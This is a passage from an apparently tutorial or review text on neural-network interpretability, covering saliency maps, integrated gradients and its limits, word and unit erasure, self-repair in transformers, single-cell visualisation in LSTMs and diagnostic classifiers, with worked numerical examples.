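A tanh unit is saturated when its output is close to −1 or 1, where the curve is so flat that a small change in the input makes almost no difference. Saturation is a likely explanation for Li and colleagues' map, since their recurrent network used tanh, but they don't report the hidden units' activations. Finding many of them close to −1 or 1 after "I hate the movie" would support this explanation.

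### Whether LSTMs have a sharper focus

From these maps, Li and colleagues concluded that LSTMs do well because they focus much more sharply on the important words. They suggested that the gates help by filtering out less relevant information. This is plausible, but three sentences are very little evidence for it.

All three sentences contain "hate" and are negative. The recurrent network also classified the two longer ones correctly, so they aren't evidence that its weaker focus led to a mistake. The bidirectional LSTM, the most accurate of the three models, didn't have the narrowest focus in the last sentence, where its saliency was divided between the two clauses. Li and colleagues don't measure focus numerically, so readers have to judge it from the colours, which depend on each network's confidence if the maps show derivatives of the loss.

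The maps may also differ because derivatives shrink less in an LSTM. Along the path through the memory cell, the derivative is multiplied at each word only by the value of the forget gate. With a forget gate of 0.9, almost half of the derivative is left after seven words. The LSTM's map could then show "hate" where the recurrent network's map doesn't, even if both networks depend on the word equally. At least one of the recurrent network's maps was misleading, which makes it hard to use the others to judge the network's focus.

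A better test would use thousands of sentences. The treebank labels single words, so one could measure what share of the saliency falls on words with a strong sentiment. One could repeat this for several trained networks of each type and check whether the networks make fewer mistakes on sentences where the share is high. One would still need to measure the words' influence another way, such as by deleting them.

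Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) made a more informative comparison in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, using two models that gave different answers. The models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They use attention, which scores how well each word in one sentence matches each word in the other. Ghaeini and colleagues calculated the derivative of the final decision with respect to each of these scores.

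In one example, the first sentence said that John had ordered a book from Amazon, or in another version that Mary had, and the second sentence was "A man ordered a book". A small model answered "neutral" for both versions. A larger one correctly answered that the John version implied the second sentence and the Mary version contradicted it. The two models' attention scores looked much the same, but the derivatives were high for "ordered" in the small model, and for the pairs "John" and "man" or "Mary" and "man" in the large one.

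Ghaeini and colleagues also paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three sentences, each requiring a different answer. The attention scores again hardly changed, while the derivatives highlighted "taking a nap" for the contradiction and "her family" for the neutral sentence. In both cases the derivatives showed which matches affected the decision, while the attention scores showed only which words matched. They also computed derivatives for the gates of the LSTMs and found that saliency was more concentrated in the later LSTM, which works on the matched sentences, than in the earlier one. Like Li and colleagues, however, they relied on a few chosen examples.

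### Copying a sentence

Li and colleagues also used derivatives to study an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a representation and then tries to reproduce the input from it. They trained theirs on 4 million English sentences averaging 22.5 words. An LSTM processes the whole sentence, and the network then generates the copy one word at a time from the representation and the words generated so far. For each new word, they calculated the derivatives with respect to every word in the original and every earlier word in the copy, and averaged their sizes over the 1,000 dimensions of each embedding.

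When the network was about to write "hate", the part of the original around "hate" had the most influence. The same was true of "movie", "plot" and "boring". The network had learned to match each word with its source without being told which words correspond. This result is more convincing than the maps of sentiment because we know that the correct source of each word in a copy is the same word in the original.

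As the copy grew longer, the original had less influence on each new word and the words already written had more. When the network wrote "boring", near the end, the earlier words "plot" and "is" had higher saliency than "boring" in the original. Li and colleagues interpreted this as the network increasingly predicting each word from the ones before it, as a language model does.

This can't be the whole explanation. "The plot is" could continue with "interesting", "thin" or hundreds of other words, so a network that writes "boring" every time must get it from the original. Perhaps "plot" and "is" narrow the choice to adjectives, and the representation determines which one. The derivative for "boring" could also be small because the network is already certain of the word, as in the example with "hate". Averaging could also understate the influence of a word that acts through only a few of its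 1,000 dimensions. Changing "boring" to "exciting" in the original and checking the copy would show how much the network depends on that word.

### Words that stand out from the average

Li and colleagues' other measure of importance is how far each word's embedding is from the average of all the embeddings in the sentence, with the difference squared in each dimension. It can be calculated without derivatives or even running the network. They reason that training should push the embeddings of important words away from those of unimportant ones, so that the important words still stand out after many layers of computation.

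With invented embeddings of two dimensions, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Embedding | Difference from the average | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0.0) | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.13 |
| hate | (−0.9, 0.4) | (−0.7, 0.2) | 0.53 |
| the | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.05 |
| movie | (0.0, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| Average | (−0.2, 0.2) | | |

"Hate" stands out here, as the sentiment words did in the maps by Li and colleagues. They note that the method only works if the network learned its embeddings while training on the task, because embeddings taken from elsewhere reflect how people use words in general, not what matters for sentiment. They also question how well the method shows the way neighbouring words combine.

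The method can't show this, because the score depends only on which words are in the sentence. Each word gets the same score in "not good but cheap" as in "cheap but not good". The average also causes problems. In "awful, dreadful, horrible film", three of the four words are strongly negative, so the average is negative and "film" stands out. The method can find words with unusual embeddings, but one needs to run the network to see whether it uses those words.

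### Adding up derivatives along a path

A simple function shows what derivatives miss and how one might repair them. Let x stand for a strong word such as "hate" and y for a weak one, both equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent:

score = tanh(3x) + 0.2y

With both words present, setting x to 0 lowers the score by 0.995, and setting y to 0 lowers it by 0.2. But the derivative for x is 3(1 − tanh²(3)) = 0.03 and the derivative for y is 0.2, so the weak word looks about seven times as important as the strong one when judged by the derivatives.

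Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. Instead of taking the derivative only at the actual input, their method starts from a baseline that represents the absence of information, moves to the input in a straight line and adds up the derivatives on the way. For input i, with baseline x′:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 for both words, x and y both equal α along the path. The integral for x is ∫₀¹ 3(1 − tanh²(3α)) dα = tanh(3) − tanh(0) = 0.995. The derivative for y is 0.2 along the whole path, so its integral is 0.2.

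| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Loss of score when set to 0 | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.995 | 0.2 |

The path passes through the steep part of the tanh curve before it reaches the flat part, so the method gives x credit for the whole rise. The two results add up to 1.195, the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients on any ordinary network.

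In practice, a program adds up the derivatives at a finite number of points. With the paper's formula, 5 points give 0.70 for x, 20 points give 0.92 and 100 points give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though an LSTM for translation needed 100 to 1,000. If the results don't add up to the difference in the score, as completeness requires, the program needs more points.

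They argued for the method using a list of properties that any such score should have. One, besides completeness, is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical scores. Garson's method fails this test. Adding two hidden units with the same incoming weights, and with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, leaves the output unchanged because their contributions cancel, but it can change the importance that Garson's method assigns to every input.

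Sundararajan and colleagues also offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of properties that each single out integrated gradients among a class of methods. A proof can't settle whether those properties are the right ones to require.

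The results on text were mostly as expected. In a network that identifies what type of answer a question calls for, "how many" indicated a number, but the name "charles" indicated a yes-or-no answer, which is an accident of the training data. In the translation network, the German "und" depended mainly on "and", and "morgen" on "morning". The most useful result came from a chemistry network, in which several atoms in a molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the network's design that made it treat these atoms alike.

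The choice of baseline can change the result. If the baseline for the function above is 0.5 for both inputs instead of 0, x gets tanh(3) − tanh(1.5) = 0.09 and y gets 0.1, so the ranking reverses. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they observed that training tends to give unimportant words small values, so zero can reasonably stand in for an unimportant word.

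Credit is even harder to assign when the inputs' effects depend on each other. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Setting either input to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method gives each input half, because it averages each input's effect over every order of switching the inputs from their baselines to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

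### Questions that the repaired scores can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a more serious objection to such repairs in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proving that integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at how a network behaves near a particular input. Suppose two networks each take a single input x, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's climbs from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Because of completeness, integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x a little further would increase the first network's output and decrease the second's.

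The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify. The theorem doesn't cover plain derivatives, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are always reliable for small enough changes.

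It covers questions about what happens when one input, or a group of inputs, moves within some distance of its actual value. Examples are whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure to improve their chances, and whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. The proof also requires that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, and that the type of network can represent functions made of straight pieces, as most neural networks can.

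Under these conditions, if a rule based on the scores is guaranteed to detect at least 80% of the inputs that have an effect on any network, it can't also be guaranteed to correctly identify more than 20% of the inputs that have none. Flipping a weighted coin would give the same guarantees. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be useful for some trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, such as measurements of wine, and three collections of images, then tested the scores on 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain derivatives and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets contained text.

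This result is consistent with the success of integrated gradients on tanh(3x) + 0.2y, where the question was different. Integrated gradients correctly measures the effect of setting x to 0, which lowers the score by 0.995. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 adds only 0.002 to the score, while raising y by 0.1 adds 0.02. The plain derivatives, 0.03 for x and 0.2 for y, are the better guide to these small changes.

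For text, the larger change is usually more relevant. Moving the embedding of "hate" a tiny distance probably won't produce another word, and people want to know what would happen if the word were missing or replaced with "like". Bilodeau and colleagues discuss medical and financial uses, and their theorem is therefore a bigger problem for those than for Li and colleagues' purpose. But the theorem still means that a high score doesn't prove that strengthening a word would strengthen the sentiment.

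Words that work together are a problem even when we measure the larger change. Suppose a phrase gets a score of 1 if it contains both "not" and "good", and 0 otherwise. If the network computes this by multiplying two inputs, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5, although removing either would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a separate score for each input fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues needed more complicated functions for their main theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of inputs instead, which requires deciding which words belong together. The group "not good" would then get a single score of 1.

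Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network as many times as it takes to find out. This always works, but it can take many runs. To check whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs affects the output, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of effects larger than 1%, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs. Removing single words takes far fewer runs. A ten-word sentence needs only eleven, one for the whole sentence and one with each word removed.

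## Erasing words and units to see what changes

A more direct way to measure a word's influence is to remove the word and run the network again. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) does this with words, embedding dimensions and hidden units. The paper criticises the 2015 saliency maps, which Li and Jurafsky also worked on, for assuming that a network's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Erasure doesn't need that assumption, so it would detect the influence of "hate" in the earlier tanh example, where the derivative was almost zero.

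The importance score starts from the probability P that the network gives to the right label. For an example e with the right label c:

S(e, c) = −log P(c)

The score for a part d is then an average over the set of examples E, where ¬d means that d is missing:

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] / S(e, c)

Li and colleagues call S a log-likelihood, but the minus sign makes it a loss, so lower is better. If erasing a word makes the network's predictions worse, S goes up and the formula gives a negative score. The tables use the opposite sign. "Masterpiece" scores +104 because erasing it does a lot of harm, and words whose removal helps have negative scores. The formula behind the tables must therefore have the numerator reversed, as S(e, c, ¬d) − S(e, c). The lowest score in the tables, −0.93, is consistent with this, because a loss can't fall below 0 and so a helpful erasure can't score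 below −1. The scores below all use the tables' sign.

### How confidence changes the score

Dividing by S(e, c) makes the score depend heavily on how confident the network was to begin with. In both columns below, the erasure roughly halves the probability of the right label:

| | Confident network | Less confident network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before erasure | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Probability after erasure | 0.50 | 0.35 |
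| Loss before | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| Loss after | 0.693 | 1.050 |
| Increase in loss | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Importance score | 68 | 1.9 |

The increases in loss are nearly equal, but one score is 35 times the other. A score of 104 is hardly possible unless the network starts out almost certain. The probability would have to fall from 0.99 to about 0.35, or from 0.70 to less than one in a thousand trillion.

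This matters for the paper's comparison of three sentiment classifiers, trained on the same treebank of film reviews as the 2015 models. With five labels, the bidirectional LSTM classified 52.6% of sentences correctly, the ordinary LSTM 50.1% and the simple recurrent network 45.3%. These are some of the scores for sentiment words, averaged over the test examples that contain them:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Recurrent network |
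|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |

For eight of the ten words in the full table (all but "hated" and "love"), the bidirectional LSTM has the highest score and the recurrent network the lowest. Li and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs are more sensitive to these words, presumably because their gates help them focus.

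A difference in confidence alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that erasing "greatest" halves the probability of the right label in both networks, from 0.93 to 0.46 in the bidirectional LSTM and from 0.39 to 0.20 in the recurrent network. The scores would be about 9.5 and 0.74, as in the table. The real difference probably reflects both confidence and sensitivity, but the paper doesn't report the probabilities needed to separate them. Averaging makes the scores even harder to interpret, because one sentence with a score of 68 and nine with 1.9 average 8.5. Reporting the plain increase in loss would have avoided most of these problems.

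Comparisons within one sentence are safer, since every word's score has the same denominator. In the paper's heatmaps of single sentences, all three networks rely mainly on words such as "loved" and "greatest", with a clearer focus in the LSTMs. In one sentence the LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark, but the recurrent network did not. The heatmaps are better evidence of the gates' effect than the table of scores, but they cover only a few sentences.

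### Words that the network does better without

A negative score points to a word that may have misled the network. A score of −0.90 means that the loss fell by 90%, as it would if the probability of the right label rose from 0.10 to 0.79. From the most negative words, Li and colleagues identified four kinds of mistake:

| Kind of mistake | Example | Correct sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The word describes the film's content, not its quality | "shame", as a feeling that the film evokes | Positive |
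| The context reverses the word's usual sentiment | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" | Very positive |
| The word describes something unreal or is ironic | "i should be enjoying this" | Negative |
| The word is in a concession | "flat, but with a revelatory performance" | Negative |

This may be the most useful result in the paper, because someone could write sentences to test the network for each kind of mistake.

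But a negative score doesn't always show a mistake, because erasing a word can change what the sentence means while the formula still uses the original sentence's label. One very positive review calls its film good but "not a classic", and "not" has a score of −0.74. Without "not", the review calls the film a classic, so even a network that handles negation perfectly should give a more positive prediction. Another review consists of the single word "brimful", labelled neutral. Erasing it leaves only a full stop, which the recurrent network unsurprisingly rates as more neutral.

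### The fewest words that flip a decision

Erasing one word at a time can't show the effect of a whole phrase, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's prediction. They used TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and had separate ratings from 1 to 5 for service, location, rooms and value. Trying every subset of the words in a 120-word review would take about 10³⁶ runs.

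They trained a second network to do the search by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards for its choices. The second network goes through the review and decides whether to keep or remove each word. If the rating changes, the reward is 1 divided by the number of removed words, and otherwise it is zero. A small penalty for each switch between keeping and removing within a sentence favours whole phrases. With a penalty of 0.01 per switch, removing three neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence would give 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31, while removing three scattered words would give 0.33 − 0.06 = 0.27.

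In the published examples, the search picked out phrases about the right aspect of the hotel, particularly for a memory network, which uses attention to select relevant words and sentences. For the bidirectional LSTM, it removed more words, including some about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model, and it did predict more room ratings correctly (39.4% against 29.8%). However, the search network takes its input from the model under study, so a long list of removed words could also mean that the search did badly.

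The search explains whatever rating the network gives, and at these accuracies most of the room ratings were wrong. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest set of words. For a 120-word review, checking each word alone takes 120 runs and checking every pair takes 7,140, which would at least show whether the search had missed a set of one or two words.

### The GloVe case

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks, such as identifying a word's part of speech. The networks used ready-made 50-dimensional embeddings from GloVe, a method that derives embeddings from how often words occur together. The researchers then set one dimension at a time to 0 and calculated its importance.

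Dimension 31 dominated almost every task. They removed it and trained the networks again, and dimension 26 became dominant. Only after they had removed both did the networks spread their reliance over most of the other dimensions. The results on test data hardly changed:

| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.954 | 0.959 |
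| Grouping words into phrases | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| Prefix | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| Suffix | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| Sentiment | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Word shape | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| Word frequency (error, lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.413 |

The last row helps to explain what the two dimensions do. Dimension 31 accounts for 55% of the variation in how common words are, and dimension 26 for 27%. Only frequency prediction clearly got worse, with an 18% larger error. Information about how common a word is apparently helped with the other tasks, but enough information was available elsewhere.

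Dimension 31 was essential to the trained network in the first heatmap but not to the task of recognising parts of speech, so the heatmap could mislead someone who saw nothing else. Erasing a dimension without retraining shows whether that network uses it, while retraining after the erasure shows whether the task needs it, given everything else in the input. Tzeng and Ma found out what the task needed by comparing five sets of inputs, and tried to show what the network used with the lines in their pictures.

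Replacing values with zero may also have exaggerated the importance of dimension 31. Setting a dimension to 0 changes it much more if its value is usually near 3 than if it varies between −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing each value with the dimension's average would make the comparison fairer.

Li and colleagues also tried dropout, a training method that switches off units at random so that a network can't depend on any one of them. Dropout spread the importance more evenly, although the two dimensions still stood out for word frequency. But accuracy on parts of speech fell from 0.912 to 0.857, so an even heatmap doesn't mean the network is better.

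### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a network gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, erasing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so each seems unimportant, even though erasing both lowers the score to 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

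*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which two parts can combine:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one part erased | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with both erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Erasing one part at a time finds causes that add up and causes that need each other, but misses causes that are each enough alone. The paper proves that the reverse procedure, which starts from a disrupted network and restores parts, finds causes that are each enough alone but misses some of those that need each other. In the table, restoring one part raises the score from 0 to 1 if either part is enough and leaves it at 0 if both are needed, so it is worth using both procedures. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since a layer of 50 units has 1,225 pairs but about 10¹⁵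 subsets.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, at least partly, so erasing one has some measurable effect. There was already evidence, though, of backups that do little while the main part works and take over when it's gone, as if Billy threw his rock only after Suzy missed.

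### Are erased inputs too unnatural?

A network has not been trained on images with a black square in them or words whose embeddings are all zeros, so if its accuracy falls on such inputs, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* raised this objection and proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

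The 2018 benchmark ranks the inputs by importance, removes the top-ranked ones from both the training and the test data, and trains a new network. Since the new network has been trained on data with gaps, a drop in accuracy suggests that the missing inputs carried information. If accuracy stays the same, either the inputs were uninformative or the remaining inputs contain the same information, as in the GloVe case.

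The main objection to retraining is that the new network isn't the one that needed explaining. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* concedes this, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) considers it a serious drawback, because a finding about the retrained network might not hold for the original. Retraining can show which inputs are useful for the task, but it leaves open which ones the original network uses.

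Retraining can also introduce a new clue. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how filling the gaps with a fixed value can reveal the right answer. If the method always blacks out the beak in pictures of birds, a network can learn that a beak-shaped black patch means "bird". One remedy fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, but this only works for images. Another uses a generative model to invent a replacement, but according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the experimenter then loses precise control over what has changed.

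For hidden units, zero can be a particularly misleading value. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the unit to 0 doesn't make it neutral, but pushes it four times as far from the middle as an ordinary false statement does. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore treat each erasure as a dose, which can be too large or too small. (Ablation is another word for erasure.) With a as the activation for the current statement, a′ as the activation for its opposite and v as the replacement value, the dose is:

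λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A λ of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. In the example, setting the unit to 0 gives −4 for a true statement and +4 for a false one, so it reverses the signal in one case and strengthens it in the other.

Researchers often use the unit's average activation instead, or its activation on another input. Averages aren't always natural either. Mueller mentions two units whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, a combination the units never produce. An activation from another input is a value the unit really takes, but the result depends on which input researchers choose.

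Deleting words from a sentence is a milder change, at least for the sentiment networks, which had also trained on short phrases. But a sentence with a missing word is still less natural than one with a substitute, so replacing "hate" with "watched" would be a useful second test.

### Later layers can compensate

Most language models are transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, an ordinary hidden layer that works on one position at a time. If one part fails, the parts after it receive a different total and may compensate, hiding the damage.

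In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can partly make up for a disrupted attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which others had suggested as the cause of such backups.

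In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the right word, but erasing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is called self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. In a simplified version that divides a vector by its length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the 3 is erased, the vector is (0, 4) and becomes (0, 1), so the second number grows although no other part of the network has reacted.

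Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show that a single erasure can be badly misleading. GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the name. Removing all three lowered the margin between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

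They also proved that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when erased alone, so no score based on these can separate them. The solution is to identify the main heads first, then measure whether each unit's effect grows when those heads are removed. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. In eight other models, adding heads chosen this way to the account of a behaviour made it more complete than adding random heads did.

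Backups may not "wake up" at all. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are often counterweights that were pushing against the main signal from the start. If a main unit adds 3 to the score and a counterweight responds to it by subtracting 2, the total is 1. Erasing the main unit removes both effects, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3, although nothing has switched on. The researchers gradually varied the main signal in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had effects that changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The effect of a unit that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. This is good evidence for that task, but they tested little else.

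Layers also oppose each other when nothing has been erased. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of models. In five, a layer's output partly reversed that of the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern, so the pattern can't be the only source of compensation.

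*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive, removed them and repeated the search to look for a backup. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models, though the search could have missed one spread thinly over many connections.

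## Reading single units and learned features

Erasing a unit shows how much the network depends on it. To find out what the unit responds to, one can run a long text through the network, record the unit's activation at every step and colour each word or letter by the value. If the text is blue inside quotation marks and red everywhere else, the unit may detect whether text is inside a quotation.

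### Colouring a text by one cell

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of two texts, *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux operating system's kernel. In their pictures, each character's colour shows the hyperbolic tangent of one LSTM memory cell, from red for −1 to blue for +1. Some cells followed a pattern that a person can name:

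| Cell | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Line length | Starts high after a line break and falls slowly until the next one |
| Quotation | Is on inside quotation marks |
| Condition | Is on inside the brackets after an "if" in the code |
| Indentation | Gets stronger as the code is indented further |

A cell that tracks line length would be useful because *War and Peace* has a line break about every 70 characters, and the last few letters do little to predict it. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM assigned line breaks a clearly higher probability. It was also better at predicting closing braces in the Linux code. This advantage was small when the opening brace was within 20 characters, grew for distances up to 60 and then slowly shrank.

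These comparisons show that the network carries information further than 20 characters, but they don't show that it uses the cells in the pictures to do so. Erasing the line-length cell and checking whether line breaks became harder to predict would have tested whether the network relied on that cell.

One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed derivatives back through only 100 characters, so it couldn't directly teach the network to remember an opening quotation mark for longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from short quotations and generalised to long ones. This is plausible, since an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, including those after the 100th character. But the forget gate has to stay very close to 1 for the cell to keep its content for that long. At 0.999, 79% of the content is left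 after 230 characters, and at 0.99 only 10%.

Karpathy and colleagues also plotted how often each gate was almost fully open (right-saturated, with a value above 0.9) or almost fully shut (left-saturated, with a value below 0.1). Each gate is a point whose position shows the fraction of time it spent in each state. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, and the researchers concluded that the cells with these gates remember values for very long periods. No forget gate was left-saturated almost all the time, so no cell consistently ignored its own past. Gates in the first layer were rarely saturated either way, which the researchers struggled to explain.

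A threshold of 0.9 is too low to support the conclusion about long memory. A forget gate that is always at 0.91 counts as right-saturated, yet its cell loses half its content in about seven characters. The plot can't distinguish this cell from one that holds a quotation mark for 230 characters. Plotting how long each cell takes to lose half its content would show the difference.

The paper gives no count of the interpretable cells. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% of the cells in networks of this kind are interpretable, which would be about 77 of the 1,536 cells in a network with three layers of 512. When someone picks the clearest examples from so many cells, a few may match a pattern by coincidence, especially if the picture covers only a short passage. An easy check for the quotation cell is to measure how often it is on inside and outside quotation marks across the whole test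 set.

### Matching a pattern against other passages

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool for comparing one passage with the rest of a text. It draws each unit as a line across the words, with the height showing the activation. They tried heatmaps first, but a heatmap draws attention to which units are next to each other, and that order has no meaning in the network.

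The user selects some words, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool keeps only the units that are above the threshold for every selected word. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or just after the selection. The user then forms a hypothesis about the remaining units, for example that together they mark a noun phrase.

The tool then looks for other passages in which the same units are on. It ranks them by the number of shared units and breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer additional units. If the selection leaves units 3, 8 and 12, three candidates might rank like this:

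| Rank | Units that are on | Shared | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 12, 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 8 | 2 | 0 |

The user sees the 50 best matches, and can colour them by part of speech or by any other label that the data has.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM that had learned to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, although they started with different words. When they selected a range starting with "has invited", the matches were verb phrases. Nobody had given the network phrase labels. However, noun phrases are very common in newspapers, so it would help to know how often a random passage of the same length is also one.

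Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis, and they tested this one separately. For every labelled phrase in part of the data, they recorded which units were on, then plotted the results with PCA. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. This is better evidence than the 50 best matches, because it includes the phrases that fit the pattern badly.

In one study, single units in networks for text and DNA rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. A network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs was easier to interpret. Some of its units turned on at the start of a familiar chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. This result and the cells for Linux code suggest that single units are easiest to read when the data has a rigid structure.

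### Diagnostic classifiers

A plot of one unit also can't show information that the network spreads over several units. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) reports this problem in networks that do arithmetic. One was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, trained to read expressions such as "(ten minus (five plus three))" and give the answer, in this case 2.

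The GRU had only 15 hidden units, few enough to plot them all. Two units changed sharply whenever the next number had to be subtracted instead of added, but one of the two had hardly any influence on the output. It was impossible to tell from the plot whether the network was using these units to keep track of the operation.

Hupkes and colleagues therefore wrote down two strategies the network might follow. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression, while the recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and combines the results later. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies store different numbers along the way:

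| Just read | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Final bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative strategy | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Recursive strategy | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

They then trained a diagnostic classifier for each strategy. This is a simple model that tries to predict the stored number v from the network's hidden activations h at the same step t:

vₜ ≈ a · hₜ + b

Training adjusts a and b but leaves the network unchanged. If the number is spread over several units, the weighted sum can still recover it.

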